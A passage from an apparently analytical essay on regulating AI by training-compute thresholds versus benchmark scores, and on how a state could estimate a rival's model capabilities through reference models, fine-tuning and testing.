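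Models with different parameter counts can use similar amounts of compute, though. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matches Llama 2 with 70 billion, and the two used similar amounts of pre-training compute. Some of the remaining difference comes from efficiency, which is known by assumption in the second state. Cohere's objection is stronger for specialised models. The Institute for Law & AI's study gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool that researchers repurposed to look for toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Such tools typically need far less compute than a large language model.

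Cohere also expects developers to game the rules by using less training compute and improving their models in other ways. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer can't cut compute without losing capability if its methods stay the same, and they doubt that post-training can make up for orders of magnitude less pre-training. But GPT-5 outperforms the larger GPT-4.5, which suggests that Cohere was at least partly right.

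Cohere would replace fixed thresholds with moving ones that pick out the models with the highest scores on regularly updated benchmarks. This would catch a small but capable model, but only after someone has tested it, whereas a developer can calculate compute before training begins. Regulators could use compute to decide which models must be tested, then use the scores to decide what happens next. Epoch AI and its co-authors similarly suggest combining compute with evaluations, or regulating whole organisations so that less depends on how one counts each model's compute.

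### What a state could do without its rival's help

Only some of these methods remain available if the rival refuses to provide anything beyond its declaration.

| Method | What the rival must provide | What the state learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models | Nothing more | What the state's own recipes can achieve at that scale |
| Fine-tuning the state's own models or open-weight ones | Nothing more | Whether a skill is close to appearing, and how much preparation adds |
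| A compute threshold | An honest declaration, which the opening case assumes | Which runs to ask about |
| Regular tests during training | The results, and a way to check them | How fast the rival's own skills are growing |
| Fine-tuning or testing the rival's model | Access to the model | The skill itself, as far as testers can elicit it |

Checking the declared compute with a cloud provider works only if the rival rents its chips, and a government may run its own data centres. The state could test the rival's model as an ordinary customer if the rival sells access to it. But public versions often refuse to help with attacks, so a poor result would be weak evidence about the version the rival's military uses. If the rival publishes the model's parameters, the state can fine-tune it and needs no declaration.

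Without access, the best option is probably to combine the first two methods. The state would train a few reference models, including at least one built for network attacks, and fine-tune them all on the same exercises. The results would give the state a measured level of skill to plan around and some idea of how much recipes differ, but would not rule out a better recipe that the state hasn't thought of.

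Access to the model would narrow the gap much further, but might not close it. OpenAI had complete access to GPT-6 Astra and at first could say only that it could not rule out the Critical level.
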